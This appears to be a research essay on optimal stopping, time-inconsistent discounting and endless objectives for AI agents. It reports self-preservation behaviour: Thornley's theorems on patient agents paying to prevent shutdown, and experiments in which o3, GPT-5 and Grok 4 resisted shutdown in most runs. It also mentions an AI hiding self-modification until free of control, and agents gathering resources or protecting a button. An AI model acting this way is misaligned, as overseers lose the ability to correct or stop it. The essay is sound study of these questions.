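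The moving-horizon button has no equilibrium of the second kind, because the equilibrium that is best on day 1 isn't best on day 2. Huang and colleagues point out that in continuous time, stopping immediately in every situation is always an equilibrium, since an agent that waits expects its next self to stop an instant later. With a daily button, pressing every day isn't an equilibrium, because waiting one day adds 1 to the payoff.

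Sometimes the agent has to randomise. *On Finding Equilibrium Stopping Times for Time-Inconsistent Markovian Problems* (2017) describes an agent that moves between two states, A and B, and values the outcomes differently in each. If it always stops in B, it should continue in A. If it continues in A, it should continue in B too. But if it continues in B, it should stop in A, and if it stops in A, it should stop in B. So no fixed rule is an equilibrium. The agent reaches an equilibrium by stopping with a probability of 1/5 in A and 3/5 in B, which makes it indifferent between stopping and continuing in both states.

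### Would an advanced AI repair its preferences?

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, argue that a rational advanced AI may well have preferences that change in this way. Economists call an agent rational if it can rank all its options without contradiction and chooses the one it ranks highest. This definition doesn't require exponential discounting, which economists adopted largely for mathematical convenience. Most other ways of discounting are time-inconsistent. Miller and Yampolskiy conclude that an AI whose utility function emerges unpredictably would almost certainly be time-inconsistent, and that an AI that takes its preferences from people could inherit their inconsistency.

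The conclusion about emergent preferences is too strong. Even if most possible discount functions are time-inconsistent, training may be more likely to produce some than others. An AI may also care about outcomes without discounting them by date. But the argument does show that designers can't infer time consistency from rationality alone.

One reply is that such an AI would modify itself. Its current version disagrees with some choices its later versions would make, so it has a reason to change their preferences. Miller and Yampolskiy describe how it could do this. An agent that uses weights of 1/(1 + delay) could rewrite itself on day 0 to measure every delay from that day. On day 10, it would still give day 10 a weight of 1/11 and day 12 a weight of 1/13, so it would wait for the 100 as planned. Each date would keep the same weight, so the weights would meet Lattimore and Hutter's condition.

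Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why the AI might not do this, at least at first. Its designers may have prevented it from changing its utility function. It may dislike such changes or find that they interfere with its other goals. It may prefer to bind its later self in other ways, such as by giving that self less intelligence or information so that it defers to the earlier plan. It may want to hide its ability to modify itself until people no longer control it. Even a few nanoseconds spent on the change could put distant resources out of its reach, because the universe is expanding. Finally, clocks that move differently or sit in different gravitational fields measure different amounts of elapsed time, so the AI may lack a single measure of delay. The last reason seems less serious, since the AI could choose one clock as its standard.

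Self-modification can also remove the best time to act. Suppose pressing the button on day t gives a reward of t. On day 2, an unmodified hyperbolic agent values pressing now at 2 and pressing tomorrow at 3/2, so it presses by day 2 at the latest. If it instead rewrites itself on day 0 to keep its day 0 valuations, it will always value pressing on day t at t/(1 + t). These values (1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on) rise towards 1 without reaching it, so the agent no longer changes its mind but has no best day to press.

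### Combining consistent goals

Miller and Yampolskiy urge programmers to choose time-consistent preferences if they can. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows that this is harder when an AI has several goals. In Pitis's example, an agent chooses between work and play at every step. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. Each goal is time consistent by itself, and the agent adds up their values:

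| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. At the next step, the agent faces the same choice with the same four values, so it plays again. It keeps playing and never works, so it ends up following the worst of these plans.

Pitis proves that no general method of combining goals can avoid this problem while meeting a few plausible conditions. The agent must maximise expected utility, be time consistent, and be indifferent between two options that serve each of its goals equally well. Every goal must also be able to affect its choices. These conditions conflict if the goals can have different discount factors and the agent's preferences depend only on its current state.

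The solution is to make each goal's weight depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies the weight by that goal's discount factor. After one step of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth about 2.68, so the agent starts work. It needs to remember only one extra number for each goal.

This makes the agent follow its first-step preferences forever, which may be undesirable if the goals belong to people whose wishes change or to several generations. Pitis suggests letting the agent commit for a limited number of steps and then start again with the original weights. In the example, it would play once in each period. Another option is to gradually reduce the influence of old preferences. If this happens slowly enough, the agent still plays once and then works, but it can adapt when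 people's preferences change. Both options make the agent a little inconsistent, but they don't bind it to its first preferences.

### Discounting by language models

*Utility Engineering* (2025) tested whether language models discount future money consistently by asking them to choose between $1,000 now and various amounts one to 60 months later. A hyperbolic curve closely fitted the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and such curves fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The main analysis excluded models whose answers didn't form a consistent curve.

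*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) found much less stable behaviour. Discount rates varied widely between trials, and the models' choices often differed from the theoretical points of indifference by a factor of 100 to 400. Written reasoning didn't help a small model with about 4 billion parameters. The model tended to justify taking the earlier reward with economic arguments that didn't fit, such as the risk of inflation over a seven-day delay.

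A hyperbolic curve for choices made today suggests, but doesn't prove, that a model's preferences would reverse later. The model might weight rewards by calendar date rather than by delay, or it might be repeating what people say about money. Researchers could test this by offering a model the same two dated rewards at different times during a long task. They would have to repeat the test many times, because a model that answers erratically will sometimes change its choice even if its preferences don't systematically reverse.

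## Rules that pick a moment when none is best

An agent with time-consistent preferences sticks to its plan, but when no plan is best, those preferences don't determine which one to choose. The agent then needs some other procedure for picking a moment.

### Getting within a tolerance

An option is epsilon-optimal if its value is within a chosen small distance, epsilon, of the supremum. For the button that pays 1 − 1/t, an agent with a tolerance of 0.01 can proceed as follows:

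1. Find the supremum of the payoffs, which is 1.
2. Subtract the tolerance, which leaves 0.99.
3. Press on the first day that pays at least this much, which is day 100.

It matters that the rule picks the first epsilon-optimal day, because every day from day 100 onwards qualifies. An agent that only has to keep its plan within the tolerance could postpone the press forever, as Eve could keep taking pieces under Meacham's rule.

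The agent faces the same problem when it chooses a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.001, it presses on day 1,000 and gets a better payoff. Every smaller tolerance is better still, but with a tolerance of zero it never presses. Under this rule, though, the agent does know how much it is giving up. If its estimates of the payoffs are only accurate to within 0.01, for example, it has little reason to choose a smaller tolerance.

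If pressing the button on day t gives utility t, the rule has no meaning, because the supremum is infinite. We could count any utility of at least 1/epsilon as close enough, which again gives day 100 for a tolerance of 0.01. But like the satisficer's threshold, this cutoff depends on the unit of utility. With units a tenth the size, the same rule gives day 10.

Even with a ceiling, getting within the tolerance may take more than a simple rule. Taylor (1970), in *A Markov Stopping Problem for Which no Entry Time is ε-Optimal*, constructs a problem with bounded payoffs that depend on a randomly changing state, in which no rule that stops on entering a chosen set of states gets close enough. An agent may also need memory. *Büchi Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2019) shows that an agent that wants to keep returning to certain states forever can't always get within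 every tolerance by looking only at its current state and the number of steps so far, but that one extra bit of memory is enough. This answers a question Hill left open in 1979. *Strategy Complexity of Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2020) extends the result to a wider family of goals that depend on which kinds of state keep recurring.

### Searching until something is good enough

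The button's payoffs are known in advance, but an agent may have to discover the payoffs of its options. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) describes an agent with infinitely many options. Each option gives the same payoff every time the agent uses it, and these payoffs are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The agent learns an option's payoff by trying it, and can use that option again as often as it likes.

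A popular method called Thompson sampling does badly here. At each step, the agent picks a hypothesis about all the payoffs at random, favoring likelier ones, and uses the option that is best under that hypothesis. Because there are infinitely many untried options, one of them always looks better under the chosen hypothesis than everything the agent has tried, so the agent never uses the same option twice and earns an average of 0.5 per step forever.

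Russo, Tse and Van Roy (2017), in *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling*, add a check before the agent tries a new option. If any options it has already tried come within epsilon of the best under the current hypothesis, it uses the one it tried earliest. In this problem, the agent settles on the first option with a reward above 1 − epsilon, which takes 1/epsilon tries on average, as it did with random offers.

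If the agent discounts later rewards by a factor d per step, there is also a good way to set the tolerance. While searching, the agent falls short of the ceiling by about 0.5 per try, so the search costs about 1/(2 × epsilon). Afterwards it falls short by epsilon/2 per step on average, which adds up to at most epsilon/(2(1 − d)). The sum of these two costs is smallest when epsilon is the square root of 1 − d:

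| Discount factor | Tolerance | Average number of tries | Total loss with Thompson sampling | Total loss with the check, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 100 | 5,000 | 100 |
| 0.999999 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 500,000 | 1,000 |

The discount factor now determines the tolerance, which is the only reason the tolerance is no longer arbitrary. As the factor approaches 1, the tolerance shrinks to zero and the search lengthens without limit.

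The main weakness is that the threshold may be too high for any option to meet. If no option has a value above 0.9, an agent that requires 0.95 will search forever. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) notes that if only the best option meets the threshold, satisficing is equivalent to optimising.

Random payoffs make it harder to know when to settle, because a bad option can have a lucky run. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026) gives a method that also allows for limited resources. In each round, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes a policy, and the agent tries it a set number of times, then keeps using it until a test ends the round. A policy that falls short of the threshold is unlikely to last long. Later rounds can detect smaller shortfalls but need longer trials, about 100 steps for a precision of 0.1 and 10,000 for 0.01.

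Options can also get worse after the agent has settled. According to *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (2026), if payoffs are stable on average and some option exceeds the threshold, an agent can keep its total shortfall below a fixed limit however long it runs. If payoffs change occasionally and the agent knows when, it can restart its search after each change, so the limit grows only with the number of changes. An agent that doesn't know when payoffs change has to keep checking whether its choice is still good enough.

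### Leaving it to a coin

When payoffs have no ceiling, an agent can choose when to act at random. With the button that pays t, it can use the earlier lottery, tossing a fair coin on days 2, 4, 8 and so on, and pressing the first time it gets heads. It eventually presses with probability 1, and its expected payoff is infinite. This is the St. Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced in 1713.

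An infinite expectation is worth less than it sounds, because it depends entirely on enormous, improbable payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* points out that the player has a 1/2 chance of winning no more than 2 and a 3/4 chance of winning no more than 4. An agent that presses on day 1,000 gets more than the coin-tossing agent 511 times out of 512. If the payoff stops growing at 2²⁰, or about a million, the coin rule has an expected payoff of only 21, while an agent that waits for the maximum gets the full 2²⁰. With the button that pays 1 − 1/t, the coin rule has an expected payoff of 2/3, the same as pressing on day 3.

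As before, delaying every press improves the lottery without changing its infinite expectation, so no lottery is best. Moving only some of the probability to later days also improves it. For example, the agent could move half the chance of pressing on day 2 to day 4, so that it presses on day 2 with probability 1/4 and on day 4 with probability 1/2. It would then be more likely to get at least 4 and no less likely to reach any other amount.

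An agent that maximises expected utility also has no reason to press when the coin lands heads. Suppose it gets heads on day 8. Pressing yields 8, but ignoring the result and tossing again on days 16, 32 and so on has an infinite expected payoff. The same is true whenever it gets heads, so the agent never presses unless it has committed itself to doing so.

The agent may not even start tossing the coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson that any chance of playing the St. Petersburg game, however small, has infinite expected utility. So waiting until tomorrow, with a one-in-a-million chance of starting then, has the same infinite expected utility as starting today.

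### Waiting for a program to stop

An agent can also start a computer program on day 1 and press the button when the program stops. As in the number game, each length limit has a best program, here the one that runs longest before stopping, but no general method can find it for every limit. Researchers have found it for some very small limits.

Busy Beaver researchers usually study Turing machines, simple idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. A machine's size is its number of internal states. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that a machine with five states and two symbols that starts on a blank tape and eventually stops can run for at most 47,176,870 steps. The proof required determining whether each of 181,385,789 machines ever stops. An agent that runs the longest-lasting of these machines at one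 step a day, and presses the button when it stops, waits about 129,000 years. If pressing the button on day t is worth 1 − 1/t, the result is within about 0.00000002 of the upper limit of 1.

Nobody knows the limit for six states. The record holder, which the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* dates to June 2025, runs for more steps than the 2022 record. Even the 2022 number has more digits than the universe has atoms, according to Quanta Magazine (2025).

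Some six-state machine may run even longer than the record holder before stopping, but as of October 30, 2026, researchers had not determined whether 608 six-state machines ever stop, counting equivalent machines once. One of them has an estimated 2/5 chance of stopping, according to the bbchallenge wiki. Choosing it over the record holder is a bet, because if it never stops, the agent never presses the button. If pressing at time t is worth 1 − 1/t, the agent should refuse the bet, which is worth at most 0.4, because the record holder already guarantees almost 1. If pressing at time t is worth t, the bet is worthwhile if the machine's average running time, assuming it stops, is more than 2.5 times the record holder's.

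Better proofs can't settle every such bet. The bbchallenge wiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports a 493-state machine that never stops, although this can't be proved from the standard axioms of set theory, even with a strong extra assumption.

Choosing a program at random is no substitute. Calude and Stay's *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* assumes a computable probability distribution over running times. For any program length and any small probability, it shows how to calculate a time after which a program that is still running has at most that probability of ever stopping. The agent could press at that time as a precaution, but it would be setting itself a deadline, and a later deadline would be better.

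Limited memory makes the problem easier. A machine with 40 bits of memory, no random choices and no signals from outside can be in only 2⁴⁰ configurations, or about 1.1 trillion. If it returns to one of them, it repeats the same steps forever. It therefore presses within 1.1 trillion steps or never, and its best plan is to go through all the configurations before pressing. But the size of its memory then determines when it presses, and a machine with one more bit could wait twice as long. If the machine can toss a coin, it has no longest possible delay, because it can wait for heads and a run of tails can be any length.

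### Changing the objective or fixing a date

Designers can also bound the objective by ignoring any value above a cap. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) gives a broader reason to do so. If an agent like AIXI has an unbounded utility function, the expected utility of every policy is undefined, under assumptions that the paper describes as mostly plausible.

Capping the payoffs helps only if they reach the cap. Replacing a payoff of t with 1 − 1/t makes the objective bounded but still leaves no best day. If the button's payoff of t is capped at 1,000, every day from day 1,000 onwards is equally good. The agent then needs a way to break ties, such as reaching the cap as soon as possible, or it may wait forever. Choosing a cap is as arbitrary as choosing a threshold.

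Binding ensures that an agent keeps to a date, but something else has to select the date.

The table compares these rules across the seven problems, assuming the agent follows its rule even when it could do better by waiting. "Tolerance" means acting as soon as the payoff is within 0.01 of the supremum, and "threshold" means acting as soon as the payoff reaches a fixed amount. In Satan's Apple, acting means refusing all further pieces.

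| Problem | Tolerance | Threshold | Coin | Program | Cap with a tie-break | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine worth 1 − 1/t | Yes, day 100 | Yes, if below 1 | Yes, but worth only 2/3 | If it stops | Yes, if below 1 | Needs a date |
| Investor whose money doubles | No, there is no ceiling | Yes | Yes, but usually a small payoff | If it stops | Yes | Needs a date |
| Immortal worker | Only for average reward | Yes, for a chosen length of holiday | Yes, but often short holidays | If it stops | Yes | Needs a work schedule |
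| Company with steady growth and risk | Not needed, year 10 is best | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Satan's Apple | Yes, after 7 pieces | Yes, if below 1 | Yes, if the first heads is final | If it stops, otherwise ruin | Yes, if below 1 | Needs a number of pieces |
| Button that a successor can press | Yes, day 1 | Yes, day 1 | Yes | If it stops | Only the tie-break helps | Yes, day 1 |
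| Button that pays t, with a 10-day moving horizon | No, waiting can always add 10 | Yes | Yes, but usually a small payoff | If it stops | Yes | Yes, day 11 by day 1's judgement |

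## Whether undetermined timing makes an AI harder to control

Two agents with the same utility function can act centuries apart, because the function doesn't determine which rule they use to pick a moment. People who oversee an AI therefore can't predict from its goal alone when it will act. If an agent wants to press a button that pays 1 − 1/t on day t, we can infer that it prefers later days, but not when it will press. If it presses as soon as the payoff is within 0.01 of the limit of 1, it presses on day 100. With a tolerance of 0.00001, it presses on day 100,000, more than 270 years later. If the designers haven't chosen a rule, the date depends on habits acquired in training, on how the program breaks ties, or on chance. This is an inference from the mathematics of the button, not an observation of real systems.

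Overseers can again predict when the agent will press if they know its discount factor or stopping rule. With a daily discount factor d, the best day to press is about the square root of 1/(1 − d), so if the overseers' estimate of 1 − d is wrong by a factor of 100, their predicted date is wrong only by a factor of 10. An agent with no further rule, which just compares pressing now with what it could get by waiting, never presses, so its behavior is also perfectly predictable.

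But overseers need to know the discount factor that governs the agent's actual choices. According to *Why wait?* (2026), researchers in reinforcement learning mostly choose the discount factor used in training for computational convenience. The trained agent may weigh the future differently in use. An agent's timing can be unpredictable even when a best moment exists. If the owner of the growing company has a private estimate of the hazard rate, nobody else can work out when the owner will sell.

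### Waiting while gathering resources

An agent that never gets round to its final goal can still do harm, even if we would rather it didn't achieve that goal. The paperclip maker that only builds factories, for example, still uses up the material around it. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, describes an agent with a reservoir of utility that doubles at every step but takes a fixed amount of utility to maintain. If the reservoir starts at 1 and maintenance takes 1 per step, then after ten steps the agent has given up 10 and could collect 1,024. The agent can always gain more by waiting longer, so it maintains the reservoir forever and never collects the utility.

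The button agent also has a reason to protect the button, because waiting is worthwhile only if it can still press later. How far it would go depends on the payoff. On day 100, an agent whose payoff is 1 − 1/t would give up at most 0.01 to keep the button safe, because pressing at once yields 0.99 and pressing later always yields less than 1. If the payoff is t, there is no limit to what the agent would give up.

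A long wait can also end abruptly. If overseers announce that they will switch the agent off at the end of day 500, the problem acquires a last day, and the agent's best plan is to press on day 500. The announcement triggers the very action that the agent had been putting off. This follows from the payoffs alone, and it means that waiting is harmless only under fairly strict conditions:

- The agent uses nothing that other people need while it waits.
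- Extra resources would neither raise its eventual payoff nor make that payoff safer.
- It can't influence whether people switch it off.
- Nobody depends on the action, and it would do no harm if it came suddenly.

The owner of a bottle of wine can meet all four conditions, at least if nobody else wants the cellar space, but the paperclip maker fails the first two.

Some researchers argue more generally that most goals give an agent reason to gain power and avoid shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to a well-known version of this argument by Turner and colleagues, on the grounds that we can learn little about how an agent will behave from facts about most variants of its values. The objection has less force against the button agent, because that agent's reason to stay in operation comes from one particular goal. It is still a good reason not to assume that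 real systems have goals of that kind.

### Patience and shutdown

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has studied how patience affects an agent's willingness to be switched off. Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proved three theorems that formalize the difficulty.

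The first connects preferences to behaviour. Suppose the chance that people press the shutdown button is 50 per cent if the agent leaves it alone, 10 per cent if the agent tries to prevent the press and 90 per cent if the agent tries to cause it. Under certain conditions, an agent that prefers to stay on will reliably try to prevent the press, and one that prefers to be off will try to cause it. Most of these conditions are mild. The agent must think at least one step ahead, have consistent preferences, and prefer a better chance of what it wants. The most debatable condition is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself.

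According to the second theorem, a useful agent will usually prefer one option to the other. Suppose an agent looks for facts and can find between 0 and 5 of them, in either a short run or a long one. There are 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run. If the agent can compare the runs in every pair, and always prefers more facts when runs are the same length, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs.

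The third theorem shows what patience adds. Thornley's example goes as follows:

1. A useful fact-finder should prefer finding nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today and nothing tomorrow.
2. Suppose it doesn't mind whether it spends tomorrow finding nothing or shuts down first. Then finding 50 facts today and nothing tomorrow is exactly as good as finding 50 today and shutting down.
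3. It therefore prefers finding nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today and shutting down. It will give up 50 facts to prevent the shutdown.

If the agent does mind in the second step, a similar argument shows that it will pay either to prevent a shutdown or to bring one about. The more patient it is, the more it will pay. To see how quickly the price can rise, suppose an agent finds 10 facts a day for as long as it runs, and people plan to shut it down for good tomorrow:

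| Discount factor per day | Most facts it would give up today to prevent the shutdown |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 990 |
| 0.999 | 9,990 |
| No discounting | No limit |

Thornley's proof doesn't depend on an endless future or a missing maximum, so the conflict between patience and shutdown also affects agents that have a best time to act. Endless objectives can remove the limit on what an agent would give up to stay on, but they don't always. The agent with the 1 − 1/t button is perfectly patient but has almost nothing left to gain after day 100, so it would give up very little to stay on.

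Designers could make agents impatient on purpose. Thornley considers this promising but points out that less patient agents are generally less useful. The idea works only if interfering with shutdown always requires the agent to give up more than it is willing to. Developers also have reason to make agents more patient, since *Why wait?* reports that discounting the future less can greatly improve performance on complex tasks.

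### When people ask the agent to stop

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies that Thornley's first theorem leaves out the request to shut down. A dog may want to eat something disgusting it has found, but drop it when its owner says so. Similarly, an agent may generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when asked, because the request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. An agent that respects people's wishes also won't be indifferent between obeying the request and resisting it, so it doesn't meet the theorem's most debatable condition.

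This is a good reply for agents that care about people's wishes or about the disaster the request warns of, but not for an agent that cares only about pressing a button as late as possible. That agent would treat a request to stop only as evidence that the button may soon be out of reach. Thornley also doubts that we could verify an aversion to interfering, because an agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of interference that came up in training, or might drop its aversion when enough was at stake.

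Thorstad also examines a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about patient agents in unfamiliar situations. For any reward function under which shutting down is best, there is another that swaps the reward for being shut down with the reward for some state the agent can keep returning to. Under this second function, an agent that discounts little enough will prefer reaching that state to shutting down, even if getting there takes a while. If training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits its data, patient agents will probably avoid shutdown in some unfamiliar situations. Thorstad rejects this assumption about training because current models apply what they have learned to new cases. For example, a model that refuses to steal a garden snake will probably refuse to steal an albino one.

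The experiments that Thorstad reviews don't involve endless objectives. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and announced partway through that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, managed to continue in 88 to 95 per cent of runs, so an unfinished task with a definite end was evidently enough to produce resistance. When the instructions told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent or less for the two OpenAI models and 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, or why the shutdown was happening.

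Another approach, based on Thornley's work, is to train agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent tries to do well however long it runs, but doesn't prefer running for a longer or shorter time. Cullen and colleagues trained such agents to collect coins in small simulated worlds. The agents did nearly as well as possible for each length, and chose between the available lengths almost at random.

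Thorstad objects that this can greatly reduce an agent's winnings. If a short run offers 1 coin and a long one offers 1,000, an agent that picks between them at random gets about 500 on average, while an ordinary agent gets 1,000. The approach also doesn't settle when to press the endless button. If nobody ever switches the agent off, all its possible futures are equally long, so it can compare them and still finds that pressing on any day is worse than pressing the day after.

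### How the horizon changes an agent's appetite for risk

Giving the agent a horizon creates a best time to act, but it can also change how much risk the agent takes. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study agents whose budget rises and falls with their rewards. If the budget reaches zero, the agent has to stop. It can't lose more than it has, so any further loss falls on someone else.

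In their example, an AI assistant tries to keep a user satisfied, and the user leaves if the accumulated satisfaction runs out. A satisfied reaction is worth 10, a neutral one 1, a dissatisfied one −20 and a very dissatisfied one −100. The assistant has three options:

| Action | Possible reactions | Average value to the user | Average value to the assistant with 10 points and one round left |
|---|---|---|---|
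| Ask for more detail | Always neutral | 1 | 1 |
| Give a moderate answer | 90% satisfied, 10% dissatisfied | 7 | 8 |
| Give an extreme answer | 95% satisfied, 5% very dissatisfied | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the user. But an assistant with only 10 points can lose only 10, so with one round left it gives the extreme answer. With many rounds left, it asks for more detail and builds up satisfaction slowly. A 5 per cent risk of ending the conversation lowers the assistant's expected total very little in the last round, but by about 70 points if 200 rounds remain and each is worth about 7. In the policies that Jarne Ornia and colleagues computed, the agent stopped taking the risky action once the horizon reached somewhere between 100 and 200 steps. With a large enough budget, it chose the action with the highest average reward.

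A person who cares about the long term can therefore get a reckless agent by giving it a short horizon. Making the worst outcome even worse doesn't help, because the agent already ignores most of the loss. In the example, the designers would have to either reward the neutral reaction more or lengthen the horizon. The smaller the difference in survival chances between the safe and risky actions, the more steps the horizon must include.

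The model assumes known probabilities, a single resource and a finite horizon, so these agents always have an optimal policy, and the results don't directly apply to an agent with no best moment. But they show that a designer who adds a horizon to get a definite date also chooses the agent's attitude to risk. With a long horizon, an agent with few resources acts carefully in order to keep running, and Thornley's patient agents resist shutdown for the same reason.

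### Exploiting an agent that always waits

Casper asks whether decision problems like these could be weaknesses even in systems far more capable than people. Casper defines an "Achilles Heel" as a flaw that persists over time and leads a system to make predictably bad decisions in rare situations, while hardly affecting its ordinary performance. Designers could introduce such a flaw on purpose.

One way of valuing the future lets expected rewards grow faster than the agent discounts them. An agent with these values might repeatedly give up its winnings and pay a fee to play a St. Petersburg game again. If it misbehaved, its designers could in principle use such an offer to get it to hand over resources.

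Casper cautions that the agent would have to follow the rules of the game instead of taking the prize, and that a plain reward for handing over the resources might work just as well. A system might also correct its flaw after learning about it, or leave the flaw out of a successor it built. The flaw might also cause mistakes in ordinary situations.

Nobody can keep a trap running forever, so an exploiter would have to charge the agent for waiting or withdraw the prize unexpectedly. Strangers could do this as easily as the designers. Bounding and discounting the rewards would protect the agent from both groups by making its expected future reward finite. For most purposes, that seems better than leaving the flaw in place as a safeguard.

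### Goals with a time limit

A simpler precaution is to give the agent a goal that expires. If the goal counts only what happens before Friday, the agent has no reason to gather resources for use after that. Its reason to resist shutdown also shrinks as the deadline approaches. For example, an agent that finds 10 facts a day and values later facts as much as earlier ones would give up at most 100 facts to stay on for the last ten days, and at most 10 to stay on for the last day.

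Limiting the size of the goal isn't enough. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers an AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, it can never be certain that it counted correctly. If it is 99 per cent sure and each recount cuts the remaining doubt to a tenth, its confidence rises to 99.9 per cent, then 99.99 per cent, and so on, so another recount always helps. These values climb towards a ceiling like the button's payoffs, but this agent already has its paperclips, so it loses nothing by recounting forever. Its best plan is never to stop, and it may want ever more computing power to carry out that plan.

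The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow suggests that an agent told to fetch milk as soon as possible wouldn't spend time gathering resources, because that would delay the milk. This is true until it delivers the milk, but afterwards it could spend forever checking that it had done so. A request to deliver the milk within ten minutes avoids this, because nothing the agent does after ten minutes can affect whether it succeeded. It may still check repeatedly until then, so short limits are safer than long ones.

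A repeated goal, such as making ten million paperclips every year, may also discourage endless checking, because taking over the world's computers to recount this year's paperclips could provoke resistance and endanger next year's production. This deters the agent only if it considers resistance more likely than a miscount. A repeated goal also gives the agent a reason to be running next year, which a single deadline doesn't.

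Deadlines also create problems. An agent with few resources left may gamble near the end of its time, as the assistant with one round left does. The agent must also understand what a deadline implies, and some language models don't. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* describes a test in which 30 models chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. A model with about 4 billion parameters chose the larger sum about half the time. Only leading commercial models, including the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time, and the smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that failed at longer horizons.

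### How patient are language models?

If overseers could measure an AI's patience, they could better predict when it will act and how much it would give up to keep running. Researchers have tried to measure patience by offering language models a choice between money now and more money later. In *EconEvals* (2025), a model chooses on behalf of a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. If its answers are consistent enough, they imply an annual interest rate. *EconEvals* also tests whether the model can follow an interest rate stated in the prompt, which helps to separate impatience from poor arithmetic.

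Studies haven't yet found a consistent discount rate for AI models. *Temporal Preference Concepts* reports rates three to eight times lower than people's. At the human rate it uses for comparison, $100 in 100 days is worth about $43 now, while at the highest rate in the models' range it is worth about $67. Other experiments have found that models discount more steeply than people. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models' choices didn't follow the expected pattern, in which a larger premium or a shorter delay makes waiting more attractive.

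Models' patience also depends on the prompt. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, found that two reasoning models chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. *Temporal Preference Concepts* adjusted a small model's internal activity directly, which multiplied the relative odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. Designers may eventually be able to set a model's patience this way, although stronger adjustments made the small model's writing worse.

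An agent's answers to questions about money may not predict what it does. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers on standard preference tests with their behaviour in games about shared resources. The tests, which covered fairness and the environment rather than patience, didn't consistently predict the behaviour. Estimates from a model's play in one game did help predict its play in another. *Why wait?* reports that people's measured discount rates also predict little about their behaviour outside the laboratory.

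A further difficulty with endless objectives is that whether a best moment exists depends on delays far longer than anyone has tested, so better data over the tested delays wouldn't settle it. Suppose one model gives a reward n months away a weight of 1/(1 + 0.01n), and another gives it a weight of 0.992ⁿ. Over the first five years, the two weights never differ by more than 0.02, so a noisy test could hardly distinguish the models. After a century, the first weight is more than 1,000 times the second. Suppose also that pressing a button in month t gives a reward of t. Judged from today, the best time to press is around month 124 under the second model, but there is no best month under the first.

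Tests in which a model repeatedly decides whether to stop come closer to the problem. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) measures minute by minute how long models hold out for a delayed reward. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) have models decide when to stop searching for a job, and Abels and colleagues note that such choices can reveal how much a model discounts future rewards. A more direct test would offer a prize that keeps growing, with no announced end, and record when the model takes it. The test would still have to end eventually, so it couldn't identify a model that would wait forever.
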